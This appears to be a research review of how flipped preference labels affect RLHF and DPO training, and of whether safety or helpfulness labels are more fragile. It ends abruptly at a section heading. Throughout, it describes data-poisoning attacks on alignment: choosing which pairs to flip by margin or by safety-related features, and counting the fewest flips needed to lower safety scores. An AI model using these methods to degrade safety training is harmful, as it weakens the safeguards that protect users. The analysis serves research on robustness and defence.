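Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that if a reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, the ideal RLHF policy earns a higher true reward on average than the starting model. This guarantees only an improvement, so the policy that still complies more often than it refuses meets the guarantee because it complies less than the starting model did.

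### What real training changes

The margin formula assumes unlimited labels on interchangeable pairs, and training that runs until the loss stops falling. Real datasets usually give each pair one final label, so a flipped pair has no correct labels of its own to offset the wrong one. A network large enough to memorise its training data can lower the loss on that pair by reversing the margin there alone. Correct labels on other pairs then help only to the extent that the network generalises from them. It may generalise readily across a thousand refusals that open the same way, but hardly at all to a single dispute about medieval law.

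Early stopping reduces memorisation of wrong labels. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *When Human Preferences Flip* that neural networks tend to pick up general patterns first and fit wrong labels later. A developer who trains for one or two passes may therefore stop before the model memorises much, but the margins may still be far from their balance point.

In DPO every margin starts at zero, where correct and flipped labels push equally hard in opposite directions. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped, the initial net push is $(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon=1-2\varepsilon$ times its clean value, or 40% of it at 30% flips. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) derives the same factor for a reinforcement learning method that uses only comparisons, where the variation between labels doesn't shrink with the signal. More data can make up for the weaker signal, but collecting it adds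 expense.

### The price in data

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) gives the classical result on how wrong labels affect learning. A learner, such as a customs official learning to recognise smugglers, uses labelled examples to choose one rule from a finite list. Each label is wrong independently with probability $\varepsilon$, and the learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

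A rule that is wrong about a share $d$ of cases disagrees with a noisy label in two ways: the rule is wrong and the label correct, or the rule is correct and the label wrong. Its expected rate of disagreement is

$$d(1-\varepsilon)+(1-d)\,\varepsilon=\varepsilon+d(1-2\varepsilon).$$

The correct rule has $d=0$ and disagrees with the labels at rate $\varepsilon$. Every other rule disagrees more often as long as $\varepsilon<\tfrac12$, so with enough examples the correct rule fits the labels best. At $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$, all rules disagree equally often, and the labels carry no information about which one is correct.

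The gap shrinks in proportion to $1-2\varepsilon$, and the number of examples needed to detect a gap grows as one over its square. The cost in data therefore grows as

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2},$$

which is about 1.6 at 10% flips, 6.25 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives the same square explicitly for a broader range of rules, and an error bound that Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derive in *Provably Robust DPO* for a corrected form of DPO implies it too.

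By this measure, 5,000 harm pairs with 30% of their labels flipped are worth about 800 clean ones, and 95,000 helpfulness pairs at the same rate are worth about 15,200. Both sets lose the same proportion, but 800 pairs may be too few to cover many categories of harm. Part of the scarcity argument therefore still holds despite the guarantee against random flips, even when nobody targets harm pairs.

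Training may also fail to find the correct rule even when the data contain enough information to identify it. Angluin and Laird show that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can be computationally intractable, even for very simple rules. Preference training minimises a smooth loss instead, which can also fail. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) describes a 2008 result by Long and Servedio, who constructed cases where random flips leave a linear classifier trained on a convex loss with near-chance accuracy. The logistic loss used with the Bradley-Terry model is convex, though large networks are far more flexible than linear classifiers.

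A recent experiment is more encouraging. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained models of several sizes on 300,000 comparisons, of which 33.6% had labels that differed from the noiseless ones. The trend across model sizes persisted, with a slightly looser fit. However, the wrong labels came from the Bradley-Terry model, so they were common on close pairs and rare on clear ones. They should do less damage than the same number of errors spread evenly across close and clear pairs.

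### A theorem about separation

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, connect tolerance for flips to how far apart the model's representations of the data are. Their theorem covers DPO and several related losses. It assumes that the model represents each prompt as a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and that the points cluster around two directions. Every answer is a single token, and token $y_+$ is better than token $y_-$ for prompts in one cluster and worse for prompts in the other. Each label flips independently with probability $\varepsilon$, and training stops after a few steps, while the loss is still close to its starting value.

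Let $N$ be the number of pairs, $d$ the number of dimensions, and $\gamma$ a measure of how tightly the points cluster. With high probability, if

$$\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac12-C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N}},$$

then the trained model prefers the wrong token on at most a share

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

of new prompts, where $c$ is a constant. With tight clusters and enough data, the error stays near zero at flip rates approaching one half. With loose clusters, the data needed grow at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, up to logarithmic factors, which is the classical cost again with an extra charge for poor separation.

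No preference dataset meets the theorem's formal conditions. The theorem requires $\cos\phi<0.2$, where $2\phi$ is the angle between the cluster directions, so the clusters must be at least 157 degrees apart, almost opposite each other. It also requires $\tan\phi\le\sqrt{\ln N}$. Together these imply $\ln N>24$, or more than 26 billion preference pairs. The constant $C$ is above 400, so even without these conditions the permitted flip rate for 100,000 pairs would be negative. The theorem is useful for identifying what should matter, but it can't show that a particular dataset is safe at a particular flip rate.

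Im and Li therefore also tested the prediction experimentally. They trained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on statements that do or don't express a given behaviour, flipped between 0 and 50% of the labels in steps of five percentage points, and averaged ten runs at each rate. The two behaviours were a desire to remove safety precautions and a willingness to make acausal trades, which are bargains between agents who cannot communicate. The average representations of positive and negative examples were 5.1 apart for the safety behaviour and 18.3 apart for the trades.

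Accuracy on the safety behaviour fell sooner. This counts against any general rule that safety labels withstand flips better, though neither behaviour involves refusing a harmful request or giving a useful answer. The result fits the theorem, which depends on separation and not on subject matter.

Separation also depends on the model. For the safety behaviour, it was 3.3 in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned version of the 8B model. For both behaviours, the instruction-tuned model withstood flips best and the smaller model worst, so how well the same harm pairs withstand flips could depend on the model.

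### Are harm pairs well separated?

Many harm pairs look like the clear case. A refusal and a set of instructions differ from the first words, so an annotator can easily tell them apart. By contrast, two explanations of how to boil an egg may differ only in a detail. The singer's address pair had a far larger margin than the running-routine pair, but two chosen examples are weak evidence about the typical pair.

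Refusal also resembles the setting of Im and Li's theorem more than most behaviour does. A model should answer a harmful prompt with an opening such as "I cannot" and a harmless one with an opening that begins to help, so a single early token can determine whether it refuses. The theorem then requires the model to represent harmful and harmless prompts differently. *SafeSwitch* (2025) found such a difference in Llama-3.1-8B by training support vector machines, classifiers that look for the widest boundary between two groups, on the model's internal states. The classifiers could separate safe requests from unsafe ones, and requests the model complied with from those it refused.

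Safe and unsafe answers themselves also produce different internal states. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, recorded a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's internal state at the last token of safe and unsafe answers. When they plotted 600 samples from each of four layers along the two main directions of variation, the safe and unsafe answers formed visibly different distributions. The difference was clearer in a 13-billion-parameter model. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports that, in agents that carry out tasks over many steps, a linear probe could detect unsafe behaviour more reliably from internal states than from the outputs of separate safety classifiers.

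Deng and colleagues used this separation in training. They combined linear classifiers from every layer into a safety score, which set how heavily DPO relied on each preference. Across three benchmarks and two automated judges, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 25.7% with plain DPO to 21.4% for Llama-2-7B, and from 10.8% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama-2-13B it fell only from 25.7% to 24.6%, even though that model had shown clearer separation than the smaller Llama. The method also trained on new answers sampled from the model, so the gains can't all be attributed to the classifiers.

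None of these studies ran the same test on helpful and unhelpful answers. Those might separate just as well as safe and unsafe answers do, or they might separate along several directions instead of one. A researcher could make a fair comparison by training one probe on PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels and another on its helpfulness labels, then checking which is more accurate.

Many harm pairs are not clear at all, such as the pairs of refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment. A dataset built from such pairs loses the advantage of clear pairs, whatever its subject.

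Where the margins really are large, a wrong label is also easier to find. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a pair whose true margin $d$ is known and whose single label is as likely to be flipped as not. Even the best possible test misjudges whether the label is flipped with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(|d|)},$$

or about 12% at a margin of 2 and 0.7% at a margin of 5. Over 100,000 such pairs, the lower rate still means about 670 mistakes, and the margins needed to catch every flip grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs. A developer could therefore repair clear harm pairs more reliably than close helpfulness pairs. Plain DPO makes no such repairs, and Luo and colleagues found that its quality fell steadily as the share of flips rose.

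Annotators may also mislabel clear pairs less often. If they err mostly on close calls, as *Ordinal Credit Assignment* assumes in one of its noise models, comparisons with a large gap keep almost their full weight. Clear harm pairs would then have fewer flipped labels in practice, but they wouldn't withstand an equal number of flips any better.

### What "asymmetric noise" means for pairs

Papers on label noise often distinguish symmetric from asymmetric noise. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines noise as symmetric when every true label is equally likely to change into any other, and asymmetric when some mistakes are more likely than others depending on the true label. Noise would be asymmetric, for instance, if annotators marked 10% of spam as legitimate but only 1% of legitimate email as spam. The term does not mean that safety labels flip more often than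 helpfulness labels.

A preference pair has two possible labels, "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better". Suppose the first answer is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators label all of those correctly but mislabel half of the rest. Then 10% of the labels are wrong, all on pairs where the second answer is better.

Now swap the order of the answers in a random half of the pairs and adjust each label to match. The model learns exactly what it would have learned before, because the loss depends only on the difference between the winner's score and the loser's. But each position now holds the better answer half the time, and the error rate is 10% in both cases. Nishimori and colleagues prove the general version. If the first answer is better in a share $\pi$ of pairs, and the flip rates are $\varepsilon_1$ when the first is better and $\varepsilon_2$ when the second is,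 the equivalent symmetric rate is

$$\pi\,\varepsilon_1+(1-\pi)\,\varepsilon_2 .$$

The equivalence relies on the order being arbitrary. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. If the two systems write in recognisably different styles, shuffling the order doesn't spread the errors evenly. Every pair in which GPT-3.5 gave the better answer still has the wrong label, and the model can learn to favour GPT-4's style.

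Flip rates that depend on subject don't reduce to symmetric noise, because swapping the two answers in a pair about explosives doesn't change its subject. Label-noise researchers call this instance-dependent noise, meaning that the chance of an error varies with the content of the example. Xu and colleagues call the usual assumption of a uniform rate ungrounded for human annotation.

Angluin and Laird had already shown that an average flip rate can mislead. In their example, every case is truly positive, but there are two kinds of case. The rarer kind makes up 10% of cases and has 60% of its labels flipped, while the more common kind has 48% flipped. The average flip rate is 49.2%, just under half. A learner with unlimited data would still choose a rule that wrongly calls the rarer kind negative, because that rule disagrees with only 47.2% of the labels, while the correct rule disagrees with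 49.2%.

Im and Li suggest that their theorem should still apply when each example has its own flip rate, with the average rate in place of $\varepsilon$. That can hold only if the rates are unrelated to content. In the earlier example, 5,000 of the 100,000 pairs concern harm. Flipping 3% of all labels is enough to reverse the preference on harm if every flip falls on those pairs, but it barely matters if the flips are spread at random.

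## The case that which pairs are flipped matters more than their subject

A third view holds that the damage depends mainly on which pairs are flipped, rather than on whether they concern safety or helpfulness. Learning theory supports this view, as does an experiment on reward models in which the method of choosing the pairs determined what the flips damaged. But the evidence conflicts on which pairs do the most damage when flipped.

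### What an adversary gains by choosing

Kearns and Li (1993) showed in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that when an adversary designs the errors, a learner can get its own error rate below $x$ only if the corrupted share of the examples is below $x/(1+x)$. For a target of 5%, that limit is about 4.8%. When the errors are random flips, Angluin and Laird showed that learning is possible at any rate below 50%.

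The proof needs only two rules that agree on common cases and disagree on a rare one. Suppose 5% of the examples are requests for a stranger's address. On everything else, both rules prefer the accurate answer. On address requests, one rule prefers a refusal and the other prefers an address. Whenever an error occurs, the adversary replaces the example with an address request that has the wrong label. If errors make up a share $\eta$ of the data, correct labels on address requests arrive at rate $(1-\eta)x$ and wrong ones at rate $\eta$. The two rates are equal when

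$$\eta=\frac{x}{1+x}.$$

At that point the data look the same whichever rule is true, so more data or computing power can't help. A learner that settles on the wrong rule gets every address request wrong, or 5% of all cases.

Kearns and Li also proved that, when the list of possible rules is finite, a learner that comes close to minimising its disagreements with a large enough sample will succeed if the corrupted share is below $x/4$. For a 5% target, the limit on corruption therefore lies between 1.25% and 4.8%.

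Their adversary can rewrite whole examples, not just flip labels. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) shows that if chance decides which examples the adversary may touch, and only the label can change, learning is no harder than with random flips. But an adversary who chooses the examples can leave the learner with a disastrously bad rule by corrupting a fairly small share of them. In the address example, as in the scarcity argument, flipping half the labels on the rare kind of pair, or 2.5% of the dataset, would be enough.

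These worst-case results show that learning fails on some dataset. In the dataset used for the proof, a model can't learn anything about the rare case from the common ones. A large language model may already have learned much about address requests from other refusals, so an attack on a real dataset could require more flips.

### How hard one flip pushes

For DPO, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* makes the idea of an influential pair precise. Its simplified policy describes each prompt and answer with a fixed list of numbers, called features, and training adjusts only the weights on those features. For one pair, let $d$ be the features of the better answer minus those of the worse one, and let $m$ be the margin. The pair's gradient is $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,d$ with the correct label and $+\beta\,\sigma(m)\,d$ with the flipped one. The two sigmoids add up to 1, so the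 flip changes the gradient by

$$\beta\,\sigma(m)\,d+\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,d=\beta\,d .$$

The shift does not depend on the margin, so it stays the same throughout training. Anyone with the dataset and the features can compute each pair's shift in advance and rank the pairs by how far they push toward a particular behaviour.

Two refusals with almost the same wording have almost the same features, so $d$ is close to zero and flipping their label does little. A refusal and a set of instructions should have a large $d$, much of it along the direction that separates refusing from complying. Two explanations of how to boil an egg may also differ a lot, but in a direction that has little to do with safety. Flipping that pair's label could make the model worse at cooking advice without changing its refusals.

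Two flipped pairs can push equally hard on the weights but move them by different amounts, because correct labels on similar pairs push back. A flip therefore has more effect when few other pairs push along the same direction in weight space, though this scarcity is one of several sources of influence.

To steer the policy to a chosen target, an attacker needs flips whose shifts together cancel $g$, the gradient of the clean loss at that target. Features have a length of at most 1 in this model, so a single shift has a length of at most $2\beta$, and the attack needs at least

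$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips. With $\beta=0.1$ and a gradient of length 20, that is 100 flips. A small $\beta$ seems to offer protection here because it weakens each flip, but the part of $g$ that comes from the preference pairs shrinks with $\beta$ too.

The attacker may be unable to reach some targets, since they can only flip pairs already in the dataset. Even deciding whether any set of flips would work is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. In a full neural network, the features also change during training, so a ranking made beforehand is only approximate.

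The formula has no term for a pair's subject, but the subject can still affect $d$. An attacker who wants a less safe model will mostly pick harm pairs, because those push the model in that direction. Selection and subject are therefore harder to separate than the third view suggests.

### The fewest flips that reproduce an attack

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) calculates the fewest flips that can produce the same result as an existing attack. It starts with a reward model with fixed features and adjustable weights. The labels affect such a model only through a weighted sum of the pairs' feature differences. Two sets of flips that change this sum by the same amount produce the same reward model, so the attacker can use the smaller set.

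Let $\delta$ list the changes that the existing attack makes to the labels, with one entry for each of the $N$ pairs. Let $P$ be the projection that keeps only the part of $\delta$ that affects the reward model. Any replacement needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert P\delta\rVert_2^2}{\lVert P\delta\rVert_\infty}$$

flips, which is the sum of the squared entries of $P\delta$ divided by the size of its largest entry. If the model has $n$ features, $P$ keeps at most $n$ independent directions out of $N$. With 100,000 pairs and 4,000 features, most ways of changing the labels have no effect on the model, and the attacker can drop that part of the attack.

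In simulations, attackers could reduce the number of flips they needed once the dataset had about five pairs for each feature. Kusaka and colleagues also prove that, with fixed features, a richer set of features never lets an attacker reach a given target with fewer flips. A reward model that represents answers in more detail should therefore be harder to attack with flips.

They then tried the method on an attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a chat model's answers longer. On 73,907 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, it removed between 8% and 13% of the flips, depending on the model. On the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF, it removed between 20% and 30%, which lowered the flip rate to between 3.5% and 4%. Removing flips also weakened the attack. On HH-RLHF, answers from Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest of the three models, grew by 55% under the full attack and by 27% under the reduced one. The method removed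 no flips on a third dataset of 3,820 pairs, where holding out a fifth for testing left fewer training pairs than the models had features.

These reductions are modest, but they are relative to an attack that had already chosen its pairs carefully, so they don't measure the gap between chosen and random flips. The proofs also treat each label as a probability that the attacker can set anywhere between 0 and 1, while most datasets have a single label per pair. The attack also targeted response length rather than safety or helpfulness.

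### Equal numbers of flips, different damage

Shi and colleagues tested the effect of selection more directly by varying which pairs they flipped within a single safety-oriented dataset. They combined two collections of safety data, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix, to get about 102,000 pairs. They trained reward models based on Llama 3.2, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on these pairs. They then flipped between 0.5% and 5% of the labels and trained new models on the result.

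Shi and colleagues chose which pairs to flip in three ways. The first was at random. The second, taken from an earlier attack, was to flip the pairs with the largest gap between the clean reward model's scores for the two answers. The third used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable theme, such as refusing to give illegal guidance. Shi and colleagues kept 32 features that differed strongly between preferred and rejected answers and that OpenAI's GPT-4o rated as strongly related to safety. They then flipped the pairs in which the preferred answer was safer than the rejected one by the widest margin, as measured by these features.

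The table gives each model's RewardBench scores, with Safety first and Chat second:

| Model | Pairs picked by | No flips | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Chance | 92.3 / 89.4 | 93.2 / 91.9 | 91.9 / 89.9 | 92.0 / 88.3 | 92.8 / 84.1 |
| 1B | Margin | 92.3 / 89.4 | 89.9 / 88.8 | 86.1 / 79.6 | 82.0 / 63.7 | 77.7 / 57.5 |
| 1B | Safety features | 92.3 / 89.4 | 83.1 / 89.1 | 79.7 / 89.1 | 78.1 / 87.7 | 71.8 / 91.3 |
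| 3B | Chance | 94.9 / 89.1 | 94.7 / 90.2 | 94.5 / 91.9 | 93.9 / 89.1 | 93.9 / 84.6 |
| 3B | Margin | 94.9 / 89.1 | 93.2 / 86.6 | 93.0 / 81.6 | 87.8 / 69.3 | 81.1 / 54.5 |
| 3B | Safety features | 94.9 / 89.1 | 86.9 / 90.8 | 84.2 / 91.1 | 82.2 / 90.8 | 75.1 / 90.5 |

About 510 flips picked by safety features lowered the smaller model's Safety score by 9 points, while ten times as many random flips left it roughly unchanged. Picking by margin did a different kind of damage. At a 5% flip rate, it lowered the smaller model's Safety score by about 15 points and its Chat score by 32, to not far above chance. The larger model showed the same pattern. All the flipped pairs came from the same safety-oriented data, so the dataset's subject alone would have been a poor guide to what the flips damaged.

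Scores from an outside model were no better a guide to which pairs mattered most for safety. Shi and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, a small chat model, score the pairs, and used its ranking to choose which to flip. With 5% of the labels flipped, the 1B model's Safety score was 91.9, almost the same as with no flips, but its Chat score fell to 76.8. The pairs that mattered most for safety could be identified from the reward model's internal activity.

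Concentration may explain part of the difference between chosen and random flips. Flipping the top 5% of a ranking reverses every label in that group, whereas flipping 5% of all pairs at random reverses only about 5% of them. If the top pairs resemble one another, as clear refusals tend to, the flip rate for that kind of pair could be very high even though the overall rate is low. Random flips also correct some labels that were already wrong. In one pair, the preferred answer begins to explain how to use somebody's personal information without getting caught and the rejected answer advises against it, so flipping the label would improve the data.

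The losses in Safety are too large to be chance variation in the test. With 5% of the labels flipped by safety features, the 1B model got 152 more of the 740 items wrong. Chat has only 358 items, so small changes there mean little. The apparent gain from 89.4 to 91.3 is seven items. The drop in Chat under random flips is 19 items for the smaller model and 16 for the larger. It is probably real, since it appears in both, but its exact size is uncertain.

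Shi and colleagues give one score for each setting, with no spread across repeated runs, but they did vary their selection method on the 1B model in twelve ways, such as reading activity from a different layer or using more features. With 5% of pairs flipped, Safety fell in all twelve cases, to between 63.4 and 80.1, while Chat stayed between 86.3 and 92.2. The direction of the effect therefore looks reliable, but its size is much less certain because the Safety scores span about 17 points.

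The combined Safety score may also understate the loss on dangerous requests, because gains on the 250 items where answering is right would offset it. If the 1B model got all 250 right, its score of 71.8 means it preferred the refusal on only 281 of the 490 dangerous requests, or 57%. The published tables don't separate the two kinds of item, so the actual figure could be higher.

This is strong evidence that selection matters, at least for reward models of this size. It can't establish that selection matters more than subject, because the experiment included no helpfulness dataset. Testing that would require a second set of runs that use helpfulness features to choose pairs from a dataset such as UltraFeedback. If 500 flips chosen that way also lowered the score on a helpfulness test by 9 points, the vulnerability would have little to do with safety. Shi and colleagues leave open whether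 their method works outside safety.

### A chosen quarter and a random half

An earlier experiment, first circulated in 2024, found a smaller advantage from selecting which pairs to flip. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, 2025) used 42,537 harm pairs from HH-RLHF and models of about 7 billion parameters. They first trained a policy with DPO on the original labels and ranked the pairs by the margin it gave them. They then flipped the pairs with the largest margins and trained again. None of the test prompts contained a trigger.

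Flipping 25% of the pairs in this way made Mistral 7B about as harmful as flipping 50% at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured harmfulness by scoring the model's answers to 200 prompts with both GPT-4 and a reward model trained on the original labels.

Labels carry no information when a random 50% of them are flipped. Flipping a chosen 25% of the pairs seems to have cancelled roughly all the information in the harm labels too, with about 10,600 flips, half the 21,300 that random flipping would need. In the reward-model experiment, even a tenfold increase in random flips damaged Safety less than the chosen flips did. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because one experiment measured a policy's answers and the other a reward model's accuracy. Pathmanathan and colleagues considered 25% too many for a practical attack.

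Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that the most influential pairs depend on the model. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, but Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. If influence varies this much between models trained on the same harm pairs, then knowing that a pair concerns harm is not enough to predict what flipping it will do. The training method may matter too. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that Rando and Tramèr, who used RLHF and a trigger, gained little by choosing the pairs with the largest reward gap.

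### Clear pairs or close ones?

In both experiments, flipping the pairs with large margins did more damage than flipping pairs at random. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports something close to the opposite. Wu trained two reward models on all 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF, one based on DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and one on Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the highest margins in one version of the data, and on the 30% with the lowest in another. Flipping the low-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, as measured by accuracy and average margin, while flipping the high-margin pairs left most of it intact.

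Wu also counted how often the retrained DeBERTa model chose a different answer from the clean one on 8,552 test pairs:

| Labels flipped | Test pairs with a different choice |
|---|---|
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, highest margins | 23% |
| 30%, lowest margins | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

By this measure, flips on clear pairs did about as much damage as random flips, and flips on close pairs did about twice as much. Wu repeated every run with five random seeds for DeBERTa and three for Gemma, so these results are unlikely to be due to chance.

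The result is surprising because a simple count of labels predicts the opposite. In an invented example of 100 pairs, 30 are clear, 40 are middling and 30 are close. Correct labels outnumber incorrect ones by 24 among the clear pairs (27 to 3), by 16 among the middling pairs (28 to 12) and by 2 among the close pairs (16 to 14), for a total lead of 42. Flipping all the close pairs reduces that lead to 38, while flipping all the clear pairs leaves incorrect labels ahead by 6. By this count, flipping close pairs should do little damage because their labels contain little information.

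Wu suggests that close pairs account for a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. This is plausible for correct labels, because under the Bradley-Terry loss a clear pair with a margin of 3 has a gradient weight of only 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a tie. But flipping the clear pair's label raises its weight to 0.95, in the wrong direction. The gradient-shift theorem, which has a counterpart for simple reward models, also implies that flips usually matter more in clear pairs. A flip's effect on the gradient depends on the difference between the two answers, not on the margin, and that difference is usually larger in clear pairs.

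Flip rate is the most obvious difference between the experiments, but it doesn't explain their conflicting results. Shi and colleagues flipped at most 5% of labels, but Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped 25%, close to Wu's 30%, and large-margin flips still did much more damage than random ones. In the simple count, a higher rate also makes flips on clear pairs more destructive.

The datasets overlap too. Pathmanathan and colleagues used harm pairs from HH-RLHF, and Wu used all of HH-RLHF, where harm pairs make up a little over a quarter. If harm pairs tend to have the largest margins, Wu's top 30% might consist mostly of them. Flipping those labels could then ruin the model's judgement of safety without affecting its judgement of helpfulness, and a test that mixes the two would show only moderate damage. Separate scores for the two parts of HH-RLHF would reveal this. But reversing the clearest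 pairs should also have cut the average margin sharply, and Wu found no such drop.

The choice of test may explain more. RewardBench consists largely of clear contrasts, so it is well suited to detecting damage from flips on clear pairs. Wu's test pairs, from HH-RLHF, are much closer, and even the clean DeBERTa model agreed with only about 67% of their labels. Any disturbance can change the choice on a near-tie, which inflates the share of changed choices. But the average margin again counts against this explanation, because it depends heavily on clear pairs and should have held up if flips on close pairs had affected only close choices.

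The remaining possible explanation is the scoring rule. Wu describes the two groups only as the pairs with the highest and lowest margins, and "margin" could mean two things. If it is the labelled winner's score minus the loser's, it is negative whenever the scoring model disagrees with the label. A model like the clean DeBERTa would disagree with about a third of the labels, so the lowest 30% would be mostly such pairs. Flipping them would make the labels agree with the scoring model, and a model trained on the flipped data should differ from it less often than before. Instead, the retrained model chose differently on 40% of the test pairs. If the margin is the absolute difference between the scores, the simple count applies, and flipping the high-margin pairs should have done more damage. Neither reading predicts the result, unless the margins came from a model very different from the two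 that Wu tested.

None of the four differences fully explains the conflict. For now, the evidence that clear pairs matter more is somewhat stronger, because it comes from two research groups and agrees with the theory, but Wu's repeated runs are a good reason to keep the question open. A rerun that published the margins and how often the original labels agree with the scoring model in each group would show whether the two sides are describing the same pairs.

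Whether clear or close pairs have the most influence also affects the comparison between safety and helpfulness. If clear pairs do, the most worrying flips are those that reverse an obvious refusal, which are more likely to come from an attacker than from a tired annotator. These flips also produce unusually high losses, which some defences use to filter data. If close pairs have the most influence, ordinary annotation mistakes are the larger danger, since people err most often when two answers are nearly equal. Helpfulness labels would then be at least as fragile as safety labels wherever they involve more close calls.

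## Whether random flips lower safety accuracy faster in reward models

No published experiment appears to have flipped equal numbers of harm pairs and helpfulness pairs under controlled conditions and compared the damage. The data for one have been available since 2022, when the first batch of HH-RLHF was released with nearly equal numbers of each kind. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons where the crowdworker reported only the weakest degree of preference, so both parts lack the pairs that annotators found hardest to separate. Wu flipped labels across all of HH-RLHF but reported a single score for both parts combined.

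In the nearest comparisons, researchers either flip labels at random across a whole dataset and score the reward model separately on safety and on chat, or apply the same flip rate to several datasets, only some of which contain harm pairs. Both designs differ from the missing experiment in more than whether the flipped pairs concern safety or helpfulness.

### Safety and Chat scores as random labels increase

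Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, which has about 8,700 training pairs. Its labels record how much better one answer is than the other, on a seven-step scale from −3 to +3. The researchers trained the models to predict the step as well as which answer is better. They replaced a share of the labels with steps drawn at random.

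A random replacement flips a label only some of the time, because three of the seven steps point the wrong way, three point the right way (perhaps with the wrong strength) and one is a tie. Replacing half the labels therefore reverses about 21% of them, or some 1,860 pairs, and turns another 7% into ties. On average the replacements favour neither answer, so half of the original signal remains, as it would if 25% of the labels were simply flipped.

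The table gives accuracy in percent on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a second public test with its own Safety and Chat sections:

| Labels replaced | Labels reversed | RewardBench Safety | RewardBench Chat | RewardBench Reasoning | RM-Bench Safety | RM-Bench Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 89.7 | 94.1 | 80.4 | 87.3 | 66.9 |
| 25% | 11% | 88.5 | 93.0 | 72.2 | 83.9 | 70.6 |
| 50% | 21% | 87.8 | 89.4 | 61.9 | 82.6 | 63.3 |
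| 75% | 32% | 74.3 | 87.2 | 72.4 | 81.5 | 55.4 |
| 100% | 43% | 48.0 | 54.2 | 66.8 | 39.8 | 42.6 |

With half the labels replaced, RewardBench scores fell by 1.9 points on Safety, 4.7 on Chat and 18.5 on Reasoning. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences carry a clearer signal, which survives corruption. But with 75% of labels replaced, Safety had lost 15.4 points and Chat only 6.9. The order was reversed on RM-Bench, where Safety lost slightly more than Chat at 50% and about half as much at 75%.

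Each row comes from a single training run, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Another set of runs, in which Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by one step, gives an idea of how much scores vary. A one-step move can create or break a tie but can't reverse a preference, yet RewardBench Safety still varied between 85.0% and 89.5%, Chat between 93.0% and 95.5%, and Reasoning between 72.6% and 88.1%. The fall in RewardBench Safety at 50% is within this variation, while the fall in Chat is somewhat outside it. On RM-Bench, the fall in Safety is outside the variation and the fall in Chat is within it, since Safety never fell below 87.8% in the one-step runs, while Chat fell as low as 62.8%. The 15-point fall in RewardBench Safety at 75% is too large to be explained by this variation.

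The Reasoning column is harder to interpret. A model trained entirely on random labels scored 66.8% on it, higher than one trained with half its labels intact. Something other than the labels must be raising that score, so the 18.5-point drop is a poor measure of how sensitive reasoning accuracy is to random flips.

HelpSteer2 isn't a safety dataset, so the Safety column measures how corrupting usefulness labels affects a skill that they don't directly teach. Much of the model's knowledge about harm presumably comes from earlier training, but that knowledge isn't enough by itself, since Safety dropped to about chance when every label was random. Training on usefulness labels seems to make the model prefer the kind of answer it already represents as better, and the labels may only need to be right more often than wrong to do that. This would explain why Safety drops so slowly at first, but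 it gives little indication of what happens when the flipped labels are on harm pairs.

Answer length may explain the later collapse. Wu found that as random flips increased, a reward model's scores depended more on how long the answer was. With half the labels flipped, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.39. Refusals are usually shorter than answers that comply, so a reward model that favors longer answers would tend to score the unsafe answer higher. In RewardBench Chat, where the better answer often comes from a stronger and wordier model, favoring longer answers might do no harm. This explanation is a guess, because Afsharrad and colleagues didn't test it and used a different model and loss from Wu's.

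Shen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024 with ordinary flips, and two of their four datasets contained harm pairs. They reported that, for every starting model they tried, flips had no significant effect on either Chat or Safety until 40% of the labels were reversed. Small numbers of random flips also left Safety roughly unchanged in the safety-oriented dataset that Shi and colleagues used. So at the flip rates most likely to occur by accident, neither kind of score changes much, and which one changes first varies between tests.

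### The same flip rate on four datasets

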